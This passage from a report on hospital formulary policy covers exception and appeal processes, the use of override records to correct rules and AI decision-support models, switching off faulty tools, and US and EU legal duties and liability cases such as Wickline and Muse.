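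Neither hospital's policy requires a written explanation of a refusal. Nebraska's pharmacist must offer recommendations, and its infectious disease specialists must suggest an alternative, so the prescriber at least learns what she can order. She may still not learn which fact was missing or which part of the rule she failed to satisfy. Officials at one VA medical centre told GAO that, because of the request form's design, prescribers might not know how to find the information they needed, and that VA then refused their requests.

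The committee's reasoning may also be hard to obtain. Toledo's committee counts as a peer review body under Ohio law, so its proceedings and records are confidential. Confidentiality lets members speak frankly about colleagues' mistakes. A hospital can keep that protection and still publish a short explanation of each restriction, which prescribers could then address in an appeal.

### A minimum specification for an appeal route

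A hospital that blocks formulary exceptions should meet the requirements below. Some are based on evidence from the systems described above, and others are judgements about what is fair and workable.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time limits start when the prescriber signs the order and run through nights and weekends | Evidence: late starts to the clock helped hide long waits from VA's dashboard |
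| Every stage has a limit, including the final appeal | Evidence: VA appeals without one could take a month or more |
| A named person is on call to decide urgent appeals | Judgement, supported by the Friday-evening calculation |
| The pharmacist arranges interim treatment when the request arrives, using the patient's own supply where it is safe | Partly evidence: delays changed treatment for 18 patients in the Canadian study. The preference for home supplies is a judgement |
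| Urgent first doses of stocked antibiotics do not wait for approval | Partly evidence: Nebraska uses this design and the Philadelphia trial shows the risk of delay, but neither measures the benefit |
| The prescriber explains why the listed drug is unsuitable, and a reviewer who refuses names a suitable one | Judgement |
| The final judge did not write the rule and can consult a specialist in the disease | Judgement |
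| Any prescriber can start an appeal | Judgement |
| A refusal states the rule, the reason, the alternative and whom to contact next | Judgement, supported by the unclear request form at one VA centre |
| The hospital records the time taken for each request and counts refusals, appeals and abandoned requests | Evidence: VA's regional averages concealed medical centres averaging up to 240 hours |
| Only rules that prevent immediate danger are closed to appeal, and they have an emergency route | Judgement |

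The hospital must also decide what happens when a time limit passes without an answer. If the pharmacy stocks the drug and a day's treatment carries little risk, the order should go ahead for 24 hours while someone finishes the review. If the drug is dangerous or the pharmacy has none, the request should pass automatically to the next person on call, and the prescriber should get a message with that person's name. These defaults are also matters of judgement. A small hospital may have to share its on-call physician with a neighbouring hospital to make them work.

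## Using override records to correct the formulary

Even if the woman who takes levothyroxine capsules gets her exception, the rule that blocked her order still applies to the next patient like her, and the committee may never hear of the case. To correct a rule, a hospital has to collect the exceptions to it, review them together and pass the results to people who can change the rule.

### From single exceptions to a change in the rule

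A useful record of an exception includes the details on the reason form, the service, the reviewer's decision and what happened to the patient afterwards. The outcome can be used to check the reason given. For example, "tablets have failed" implies that capsules will do better, and a later thyroid test can check that. An analyst groups the records by drug, reason, service and outcome, a pharmacist reads a sample of charts from each group, and the committee then chooses a response.

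| What the review finds | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Many patients need the drug, and no listed drug works as well for them | Add the drug |
| The same kind of patient keeps qualifying for an exception | Rewrite the criterion so that these patients no longer need one |
| Prescribers did not know about a suitable alternative | Teach them, or improve the flag |
| The exceptions are few, varied and justified | Leave the rule alone and keep the exception process quick |

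Poor records make this grouping difficult. In the two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of the medication alerts they overrode. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", so about four-fifths of the overrides have no recorded explanation. Clinicians typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as one letter repeated. Hospitals that want to pool their records also need common categories for override reasons, and Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) discuss how to standardise them in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*.

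A high override rate does not always mean that a rule should change. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, and found that 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had steady override rates of 86% to 99%. An expert panel attributed four of those eight to regulatory requirements, so the hospital could not simply remove them.

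### Nebraska's 30-use trigger

At Nebraska Medicine, the formulary subcommittee and pharmacy managers receive a report on nonformulary drugs every six months. If a drug has been used more than 30 times in that period, the hospital considers assessing it for the formulary or writing clinical guidance on it. Under Nebraska Medicine's *Additions/Deletions to Formulary* (2004), pharmacists, clinical nutrition therapists, and physicians on the active or consulting staff can ask the committee to add a drug without waiting for it to reach that threshold.

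The trigger takes little effort to run, and it brings steady demand to the committee's attention even if no physician has time to write a proposal. But the policy does not define a "use", so the trigger could be set off by one patient taking a daily drug for 31 days if each dose counts, or only by 31 patients if each patient counts once.

A raw count can also direct attention to the wrong drug. In the hypothetical example below, each use is one patient treated over six months.

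| Nonformulary drug | Uses | Patients with the relevant condition | Rate of use | Justified on chart review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branded heartburn drug | 45 | 3,000 | 1.5% | 9 of 45 |
| Levothyroxine capsule | 6 | 400 | 1.5% | 6 of 6 |
| Drug for a rare epilepsy | 4 | 5 | 80% | 4 of 4 |

Only the heartburn drug was used more than 30 times, but reviewers found most of those uses unjustified, so the committee should probably respond with guidance. The epilepsy drug stands out for its rate of use, since nearly every patient with the disease needed it, and the pharmacy might keep a few days' supply for the next patient. The capsule has the same rate of use as the heartburn drug and stands out only in the chart review. The committee could then release capsules automatically when a patient's record documents that tablets have failed.

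Rates are also fairer to small hospitals. A hospital a quarter of the size, with the same kinds of patients, would record about 11 uses of the heartburn drug and never reach the trigger.

Six justified exceptions out of six is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 54% to 100%. For rare drugs, a committee could combine two years of records or share data with other hospitals. It could also check outcomes among patients whose physicians dropped the request, since the count leaves them out. If two of three patients who switched from capsules to tablets came back with abnormal thyroid levels, the committee would have learned something important.

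### Angry comments and faulty rules

Override records can also reveal that the software is applying a rule wrongly. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed strong frustration in some comments. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated all 120 rules that had received at least 10 comments over nearly two years (*Cranky comments*, 2018). They read up to 50 comments for each rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

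One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that red cells in the sample had burst. After the hospital corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule reminded clinicians to check blood levels of ciclosporin, a transplant drug, in patients who were using it only as eye drops.

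Neither of these was a formulary rule, but a formulary rule can fail in the same way. If a hospital restricted ciclosporin to transplant services and the programmer forgot to specify the route by which the patient takes the drug, the software would block ciclosporin eye drops too. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases of route-related faults in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*.

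Aaron and colleagues classed 62 of the 120 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement. Those 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules that fired during the period. The definition of "broken" was strict, since one alert that contradicted the rule's stated logic was enough. But the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments, so the true number of faults was probably higher.

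The wording of the comments was a better guide to faulty rules than their frequency. When the researchers ranked rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected from a random order. When they ranked rules by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A statistical classifier trained on labelled comments found 17, which hardly justified the extra work. The hospital now sends its rule-maintenance team a daily email that lists every comment from the previous 24 hours and highlights the angry ones. For hospitals with too many comments to read, *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a large language model to summarise them.

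Clinicians can only complain about an alert they see. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults often last a long time and are especially hard to detect when they stop a rule from firing. If a software upgrade disabled the restriction on tocilizumab, for example, orders would go through with no alert to override. A hospital can catch such failures by tracking how often each rule fires. The Mayo team looked for points where an alert's frequency began to change at least twofold in either direction.

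A sudden change can reflect new circumstances in the hospital rather than a coding error. In April 2023 a Mayo alert about isolating infectious patients began firing far more often. Specialists found nothing wrong with its logic, but the hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The more than 30 members of Mayo's expert panel were unfamiliar with the alert. A formulary rule could go wrong in the same way when a shortage or a new guideline changes what prescribers need, so each rule should have a named owner who would know about such changes.

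### Training a model on overrides

In April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude proposed in *Learning from Disagreement* that AI systems should learn directly from overrides. They compared an override to the human feedback that developers use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. A physician who rejects one drug and orders another makes a similar choice, using expert knowledge to treat a real patient.

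Their system would record the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected it, and what they did instead. It would also record who the clinician was, how the organisation is paid, and the patient's later outcome. It would then sort each override into one of five types.

| Type | Why the clinician overrode | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
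| Context | She knew something that was not in the record | The patient information it uses |
| Judgement | She had the same information and disagreed | Its ranking of treatments |
| Workflow | She agreed but had no time or staff | Nothing |
| Protocol | A local rule required something else | Its information about local rules |
| Capability | She lacked the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The support it gives her |

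The software would infer the type of each override from what the clinician ordered instead, their past decisions, their colleagues' decisions and any reason they gave. Clinicians would not have to label overrides themselves. Inferring the type is difficult because many overrides are not disagreements. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease. For 650 of those overrides (88%), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A model that counted every override as a rejection would misclassify most of these.

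Singh and colleagues would give more weight to clinicians whom the system rates as more capable. The weight is

$$w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta_0$ gives everyone some weight, and $\beta_1$ sets how much capability adds. The aim is to keep good advice that many clinicians find hard to follow. Suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians reject a sound recommendation because they have never started the drug themselves, and the 15 experienced ones accept it. An unweighted count would go against the recommendation.

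If the 35 have a $\kappa$ of 0.2, the 15 have a $\kappa$ of 0.9, and the constants are 0.1 and 1, the rejections weigh 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the recommendation stands. Raising $\beta_0$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reverses the result, with rejections outweighing acceptances by 24.5 to 21. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on the value someone chooses for $\beta_0$.

The estimate of $\kappa$ raises a more serious problem for clinical autonomy. The system would rate a clinician as capable when its own model predicts her decisions well. A specialist who correctly disagrees with the model because she treats unusual patients could therefore receive a low rating, and her overrides would count for less. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the model against patient outcomes, rejecting it if its preferred treatments are associated with worse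 outcomes. They add that this requires careful causal analysis, because sicker patients may do badly whatever drug they receive.

This proposal has no published test results. Singh and colleagues say it grew out of work on a single platform and that validation is under way. It also fits hospital formularies poorly. They designed it for long-term care, where they estimate that 50 clinicians could generate 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months. A nonformulary drug at Nebraska's threshold would generate 31 records. Singh and colleagues themselves describe hospital alerts as one-off events with little context or follow-up.

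Several of the dangers they identify apply to any hospital that learns from overrides, whether or not it uses a model. If senior physicians share a habit because they trained in the same place, giving them extra weight makes the habit look like good practice. A hospital can detect this by comparing its practice with guidelines and other hospitals. Acceptance can also be misleading. One of their hypothetical clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking about them, which is automation bias, and the system may count this as agreement. A physician who has stopped objecting after losing three arguments with the pharmacy would look the same in the data.

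Override records can also miss errors. Once a model stops recommending a treatment, no one can accept or override that recommendation, so the records provide no evidence that the model was wrong. The same problem arises when a drug is missing from the order screen's search list. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing recommendations that the system has stopped making.

They would also retrain the recommendation model monthly. HCA allows four months just to put a formulary change into effect, so the model could change its preferred drug several times before one committee decision took effect. It would be safer to use override data to propose changes for the committee to vote on.

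### Whether reports should name prescribers

An individual request has to name a contact, but it is less clear whether a committee's summary report should also list prescribers. Nebraska Medicine reports trends by drug, but its subcommittee can request figures for services or individual prescribers when it considers them necessary. Singh and colleagues would go further and give supervisors a dashboard showing which clinicians have gaps in which areas.

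Naming prescribers has advantages. If one physician accounts for 20 of a drug's 31 uses, a short conversation with her may work better than a new rule for everyone. She may not know about the formulary alternative, or she may run the hospital's only clinic for a rare disease. Comparing physicians with their colleagues can also alert them to habits they had not noticed. HCA's antibiotic trials offer some support for this, although feedback on individual clinicians was only one part of the programme.

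That experience may not apply to formulary exceptions. Discouraging refusals made sense at HCA, where most proved unnecessary, but most nonformulary overrides in Boston were justified. A physician who knows her name will appear on a list may stop asking for drugs her patients need, and the hospital would see only that her override numbers had improved.

Individual figures are also unreliable. Suppose a hospital reviews 10 overrides from each of 100 prescribers, all of whom share Boston's 17.2% rate of inappropriate overrides. By chance alone, about eight prescribers would have four or more overrides judged inappropriate. Those eight would appear among the worst in a published ranking even though they were no worse than their colleagues. Ranking by the number of requests would be worse, because it would penalise physicians with unusual patients.

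On balance, committee reports should give figures by drug, rule and service, and each prescriber should privately see her own figures beside those of colleagues with similar patients. A clinical lead could look at named records when chart review, not just a high count, suggests a problem. This keeps most of the educational value of named reports and gives prescribers less reason to avoid requesting exceptions. If the hospital introduces named reports, it should check whether requests decline for patients who would have qualified for an exception.

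### Switching off a faulty rule or model

A committee that meets monthly cannot respond in time to a rule that is harming patients now. The faulty potassium rule produced about 500 unnecessary alerts a week, or roughly 70 a day. Clinicians could override those alerts, but a hard stop with the same fault would have blocked about 70 proper orders a day.

In *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reported in September that hospital technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now want the way to shut off an AI tool to be designed before the tool launches. The same principle suits ordinary formulary rules, which can block just as many orders as an AI tool.

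A plan should name who can act and how quickly. The on-call pharmacist should be able to turn a faulty hard stop into a soft stop within minutes, without asking the committee. The software team can then repair the rule, and the committee's chair can confirm or reverse the change the next working day. An absolute block on a dangerous drug needs more care. If the block on neuromuscular blockers wrongly stops orders for intensive care patients, a pharmacist should release those orders individually and leave the block on elsewhere. These roles and times are a proposal, and a hospital should rehearse them at night as well as during office hours.

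Any physician or pharmacist should be able to report a fault in a model, and a named clinical lead on call should be able to suspend it within the hour. Staff reports matter because models can deteriorate gradually. In *The AI investment strategy for health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review), Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at Rush in Chicago, says he relies on front-line staff to notice when an AI tool goes wrong. In the same article, Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore Health System says health systems are much better at adding technology than removing it.

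Shutting off a tool can cause harm if nothing replaces it. Without the Heidelberg conversion program, staff would have to switch patients' home drugs by hand again, with the errors that brings. The shut-off plan therefore needs a fallback, such as a printed conversion table and an extra pharmacist. In National Law Review's *Enterprise AI*, the health lawyer Alaap Shah warns that disabling a deeply embedded tool could disrupt an organisation's operations, and he advises agreeing on exit terms with the vendor beforehand. A hospital should also be able to suspend the tool without waiting for the vendor's support desk.

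Staff also need to know which tools are running. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. Mount Sinai has more than 100 uses of AI, and an independent team there tests the higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. It would make sense to give such a team the authority to keep a model switched off until someone has fixed it.

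### Four measures to publish

A hospital can report how its formulary exceptions are working with four measures, each calculated separately for hard and soft stops.

| Measure | Formula | Publish alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ exception flags shown | The number of flags |
| Share upheld on review | Overrides judged justified ÷ overrides reviewed | The size of the sample, which should be random |
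| Time to drug | Time of first dose − time the prescriber signed the order | The median, the slowest tenth and the number of patients who never got the drug |
| Difference between patient groups | A measure in one group − the same measure in another | The number of patients in each group |

For hard stops, an override means an order that someone released after the prescriber objected.

The override rate is easy to misread without the share of overrides that reviewers uphold as justified. Suppose prescribers at a hospital override 600 of 1,000 flags in a year, and reviewers uphold 83% of the overrides, or 498. The next year, with similar patients, prescribers override only 400 of 1,000 flags, and the share upheld is still 83%. Justified overrides have fallen to 332, so about 166 patients who would have received a suitable exception the year before did not get one, even though the drop in the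 override rate from 60% to 40% might look like success. If prescribers had just become more careful, the share upheld should have risen.

Comparing patient groups can reveal unfairness that the overall figures don't show. A patient who needs an interpreter may find it harder to explain why a formulary drug failed, so her physician may have less to write on the request. Suppose reviewers uphold 180 of 200 requests for patients who speak the hospital's main language (90%) and 30 of 40 for those who need an interpreter (75%). The gap of 15 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 29, but it is large enough to justify reading the charts behind the ten refused requests in the interpreter group. The hospital should also compare the number of requests per 1,000 patients in each group, because some patients' drug failures may never have led to a request.

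## Legal duties and liability when software limits a prescriber

A one-sentence Medicare rule requires a hospital's medical staff to establish a formulary system "to assure quality pharmaceuticals at reasonable costs" (42 CFR 482.25, *Condition of participation* on pharmaceutical services). The official 2020 print of the Code of Federal Regulations has the same wording, and the section was still in the code in June 2026.

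The rule gives the medical staff responsibility for the formulary, which supports the view that a formulary is a limit physicians set for themselves rather than an outside constraint. But it doesn't cover how a prescriber obtains an unlisted drug, how long she may have to wait or how strictly software may block her.

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes a manual that instructs hospital surveyors to check that formulary drugs are available and to ask nurses whether prescribed drugs arrive on time. Frequent delays are a reason to question the pharmacy director further. Surveyors might therefore ask a hospital to explain why its formulary exceptions regularly take three days, but the hospital would not have missed a federal deadline.

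### What changed in accreditation in 2026

Many hospitals show that they meet Medicare's conditions through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private body. Its standards used to require each hospital to follow a process for selecting, approving and procuring drugs not on its formulary. The Commission dropped that requirement on 1 January 2026, along with its list of criteria for choosing drugs and the required annual review of the formulary. Hospitals must still maintain a formulary, with strengths and doses, and make it readily available to the staff who manage drugs.

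It is unclear how much this changes in practice. The Joint Commission gave each deletion the same label, which means either that a more direct requirement replaced the old one or that its substance moved into guidance for surveyors. That guidance is now in the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026). In its training webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025), it told hospitals that the concepts were the same and that a hospital complying in 2025 would still comply in 2026. A surveyor may well still ask how physicians get unlisted drugs, but a physician who wants a better exception process can no longer cite a numbered standard that requires one.

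Other standards affect software more directly. Under the 2026 text, a hospital may use electronic order sets and protocols only if its medical staff and nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them and they are consistent with nationally recognised guidelines. A hospital that let a model rewrite its pneumonia order set overnight would probably breach this standard, even if the new version was good.

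Physicians have a stronger right to be heard about whether a patient should stay in hospital than about a refused drug. Before a hospital's utilisation review committee decides that a Medicare or Medicaid patient no longer needs to stay, it must consult the responsible practitioner and let her present her views. If she disagrees, at least two committee members must make the decision. Nobody professionally involved in the patient's care may do the review, and the committee must notify the patient in writing within two days. The standards set no comparable procedure for a refused drug, although a hospital could easily copy this one.

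### When ordering software counts as a medical device

Software that influences treatment can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version of the guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January.

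Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists four conditions that software must meet to qualify. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or the drug's labelling. It must support a health professional or give her recommendations. It must also let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

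The fourth condition matters most for formulary prompts. National Law Review lists its requirements, including plain-language explanations of the inputs, data sources, validation and limitations, along with the facts about the particular patient. An MRSA prompt that showed only a percentage would probably fail this condition. It would have a better chance if it also showed the answers behind the estimate and warned of missing records.

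A good explanation is of little use to a clinician who has no time to read it. The FDA says software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency has moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth. It still hasn't defined "time-critical", so the maker of a prompt about antibiotics for suspected sepsis can't be sure whether the term covers it.

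The FDA used to expect software to offer a list of options. Under its 2026 guidance, it will no longer enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. A prompt that proposes only ceftriaxone could therefore qualify. This is an enforcement policy, which the agency can reverse more easily than Congress can change the statute.

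Hard stops fit the exemption less well. CITI Program, a research-training organisation, says exempt software should inform a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and gives guideline-based order sets and drug-interaction alerts as typical examples. Software that refuses a vancomycin order because a model estimates a low risk of MRSA is directing treatment. But software outside this exemption is a device only if it also meets the general definition, which depends on whether it is intended for diagnosis or treatment. The statute also exempts administrative software, including software for managing inventory. A block on levothyroxine capsules because the pharmacy doesn't stock them looks more like inventory control than medicine, though this is an interpretation of the statute. A block justified partly by cost and partly by safety would be harder to classify.

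Whether software is legally a medical device mainly determines what its maker must do before and after selling it. Device status does not give a prescriber the right to override a formulary rule.

### Discrimination through decision tools

The federal rule that applies most broadly to ordinary formulary software concerns discrimination. Under 45 CFR 92.210, health programmes that receive federal money must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

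The rule covers simple tools as well as AI, including paper flowcharts used for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A hospital therefore can't avoid it by replacing a model with a handwritten rule. If a formulary restricts a drug to patients under 65, the hospital should know that the restriction uses age and be able to explain why.

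Some unfairness arises without any such input. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld fewer requests for patients who needed interpreters, although the software never recorded anyone's national origin. The duty to search for risky inputs might not apply there, but the general ban on discrimination still would, as would section 92.201, which requires free, accurate and timely language assistance.

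Section 92.205 may help patients who cannot use the listed form of a drug. It requires reasonable modifications to policies when needed to avoid disability discrimination, unless the changes would fundamentally alter the service. A stroke patient who cannot swallow tablets could argue that the hospital must modify a tablets-only rule for him. The regulation does not mention formularies, so this too is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one.

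A court has struck down part of the regulation, but not these provisions. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions on gender identity on 22 October 2025, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The health department announced on 1 June 2026 that it would follow the ruling and that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026), and its notice was published the next day (Federal Register, 2026). In July the online code still contained section 92.210, but it also still contained the vacated words on gender identity, so a reader needs the notice to know which parts the department will enforce.

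### Why most state AI laws miss the formulary

The state laws closest to a right to a human decision govern insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and disability insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not group data alone. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

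| Law | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (in force January 2025) | Health plans and disability insurers | A qualified professional decides medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 (September 2025) | Utilisation review agents, who assess care for payers | No automated system may make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Arizona HB 2175 (July 2026) | Health insurers | A medical director individually reviews denials based on medical necessity |
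| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | Health care practitioners | A practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations reviews the records it creates and tells patients about its use |

The three insurance laws regulate coverage decisions. When a hospital pharmacy refuses to supply levothyroxine capsules, the woman's insurer has not denied anything and may be willing to pay. SB 1120 could still apply to a hospital or medical group when it reviews care on a health plan's behalf, because the law covers plans that work through other organisations. It would not apply to the hospital's decisions about what its own pharmacy stocks.

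Texas SB 1188 does apply to bedside care, but it puts the duty on the clinician. A physician who uses a model's antibiotic recommendation must stay within her licence and review what the model adds to the record. The law does not require her hospital to let her override the model. Since January 2026, a second Texas law, HB 149, has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. This disclosure may help patients ask questions, but it does not change which drug they receive.

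### The European Union

Most simple formulary rules do not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. It would therefore cover a model that estimates the risk of a resistant infection, but not the tocilizumab restriction.

Such a model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The EU's device regulation usually requires that assessment for software that informs treatment decisions. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a function of prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. A function that only checks whether a drug is in stock is much less likely to be a medical device.

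Systems can also qualify as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. One could argue that a public hospital's model does this when it determines who qualifies for a restricted drug. The Act's wording allows this reading but does not settle the question.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the overseer to be the prescriber. A hospital could probably comply by letting an on-call pharmacist release blocked orders, but probably not if nobody on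 duty could lift a model-driven block.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as assessing eligibility for public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The physician who accepts a limit without protest

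When a patient is harmed after a refusal, negligence law matters more than any of these rules. The best-known American case on a physician who gave way to a cost rule is *Wickline v. State of California*, which involved a public insurer. Judge Rowen (1986) wrote the opinion for a state appeal court.

Lois Wickline had surgery in January 1977 to replace part of a blocked artery, followed by two more operations within a week. Her surgeon wanted her to stay eight days beyond her planned discharge, partly so that he could save her legs if a clot formed. A nurse working for Medi-Cal, California's insurance programme for people on low incomes, doubted that she needed the full eight days and telephoned one of the programme's physicians. He approved four days without seeing the request form and, it appears, without consulting a vascular specialist. He later testified that he had relied on signs such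 as her ability to walk with help, and had assumed that her temperature and diet were normal because the form did not mention them.

Wickline's three physicians knew they could telephone to ask for a longer stay, but none did. Wickline went home on 21 January, came back nine days later with a clot and an infection, and lost her leg. Her surgeon testified that she would have kept it if she had stayed for the full eight days. Another of her physicians saw no connection between the discharge and the amputation.

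A jury found against the state, but the appeal court reversed the verdict. Rowen wrote that a physician who "complies without protest" with a payer's limit that conflicts with his medical judgement remains ultimately responsible for his patient. The surgeon felt intimidated by Medi-Cal, but he was not powerless. Medi-Cal had not overridden his judgement about the discharge, because nobody had asked it to reconsider.

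The court also warned that payers can be liable when a defect in the design or operation of a cost-control system leads to a medically inappropriate decision, for example when appeals are "arbitrarily ignored or unreasonably disregarded or overridden". This readily applies to a formulary that sends appeals to an inbox nobody reads at weekends.

*Wickline* did not hold a physician liable, although people often cite it as if it did. The patient's claim was against the state, and every medical witness agreed that the discharge met the professional standard of the time. The passage about protest therefore went further than the result required. In *Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California* (1990), another California appeal court called such language unnecessary to the decision. The court allowed a claim over the suicide of a man who had left hospital after his insurer's reviewer refused further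 days. The physician's failure to ask for reconsideration did not automatically clear the reviewer of liability.

In *Wickline*, California's hospital and medical associations sided with the patient, arguing that Medi-Cal should be held responsible for cost limits that interfered with proper treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court to Rule on Claim That State Forced Amputation*. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed the review in 1987, so the appeal court's opinion stands. Courts in other states may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

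### From a payer's limit to a hospital's own rule

*Muse v. Charter Hospital*, a North Carolina case, is closer to a formulary case because the rule was the hospital's own. Joe Muse, aged 16, entered a psychiatric hospital in June 1986 with depression and suicidal thoughts. On 31 July, after his discharge, he took a fatal overdose. The jury found that the hospital had a policy requiring physicians to discharge patients when their insurance ran out, and that it had interfered with his physician's judgement, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Muse v. Charter Hospital of Winston-Salem, Inc*. The hospital presented evidence that his condition had improved by the time he left.

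A divided appeal court upheld the judgment, and the Supreme Court of North Carolina affirmed it in a single word in *Muse v. Charter Hospital of Winston-Salem, Inc.* (1995). LexPlug's *Muse v. Charter Hospital of Winston-Salem, Inc. Case Brief* states the resulting rule as a duty not to adopt policies that interfere with physicians' independent medical judgement.

Taken literally, that would make almost every formulary unlawful, which can't be right when Medicare requires hospitals to have one. The policy in *Muse* depended on a patient's insurance, not his condition. A formulary restriction usually has a clinical reason, physicians have voted on it, and a patient who doesn't fit can get an exception. *Muse* poses a much greater legal risk to a hospital whose exception process exists only on paper or whose software blocks a drug when no one is available to release it. The case did not involve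 drugs or software, so this is an argument for extending *Muse* rather than something the court held.

*Wickline* may extend to hospital rules. If a physician must protest a payer's refusal, she should probably also have to protest one from her own hospital's pharmacist. But a hospital has more control over its physicians than Medi-Cal had, because it can discipline them and its software can block the refused order. A court might reasonably expect less from a physician who had no route of appeal, though she would still have to care for the patient by other means, such as a safe substitute, the patient's own supply or a transfer.

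### Protection for physicians who protest

A duty to protest is hard to meet if a physician can lose her job for protesting. California addresses this in section 2056 of its Business and Professions Code, which refers to *Wickline* by name and makes it contrary to public policy to dismiss or penalise a physician principally for advocating medically appropriate care. Advocacy includes appealing against a payer's refusal and protesting against a decision, policy or practice that she reasonably believes impairs her ability to provide such care. This definition is broad enough to cover her own hospital's formulary.

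The section protects physicians who protest a decision to deny a drug, but hospitals may still enforce reasonable peer review and utilisation review rules. A physician who appeals and loses therefore can't order the drug anyway.

Pharmacists, nurses and residents may need to rely on a different law, such as section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code, which bars hospitals from retaliating against employees and medical staff who complain about the quality of care. If a hospital acts against someone within 120 days of their complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital can show otherwise. This could protect a pharmacist who reports that a faulty rule is blocking proper orders. Protection in other states varies.

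### One harmed patient and four possible defendants

Suppose a man has been free of seizures for years on an epilepsy drug that is not on the hospital's formulary. He arrives by ambulance on a Friday night without his tablets, and the software blocks the physician's order for the drug. The physician explains why the man needs it, but a pharmacist refuses the request and recommends a formulary drug, which the physician orders instead. On Sunday the man has a prolonged seizure that leaves him with brain damage, and he sues in an American court.

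He would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury. The claim could fail on causation alone, because the illness that brought him to hospital might have triggered the seizure even on his usual drug. Wickline's physicians disagreed about this kind of question.

The prescriber's position depends mainly on whether a competent physician would have accepted the substitute. If so, she was not negligent and had no reason to protest. If she believed the switch was dangerous and made it anyway, *Wickline* suggests that she can't shift responsibility to the pharmacist, although no physician's liability was at issue in that case. Her position would be much stronger if the record showed that she had appealed, asked whether the patient's family could bring the tablets and ordered closer monitoring. A documented override can also count against a physician,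 because it proves that she saw a warning before going ahead.

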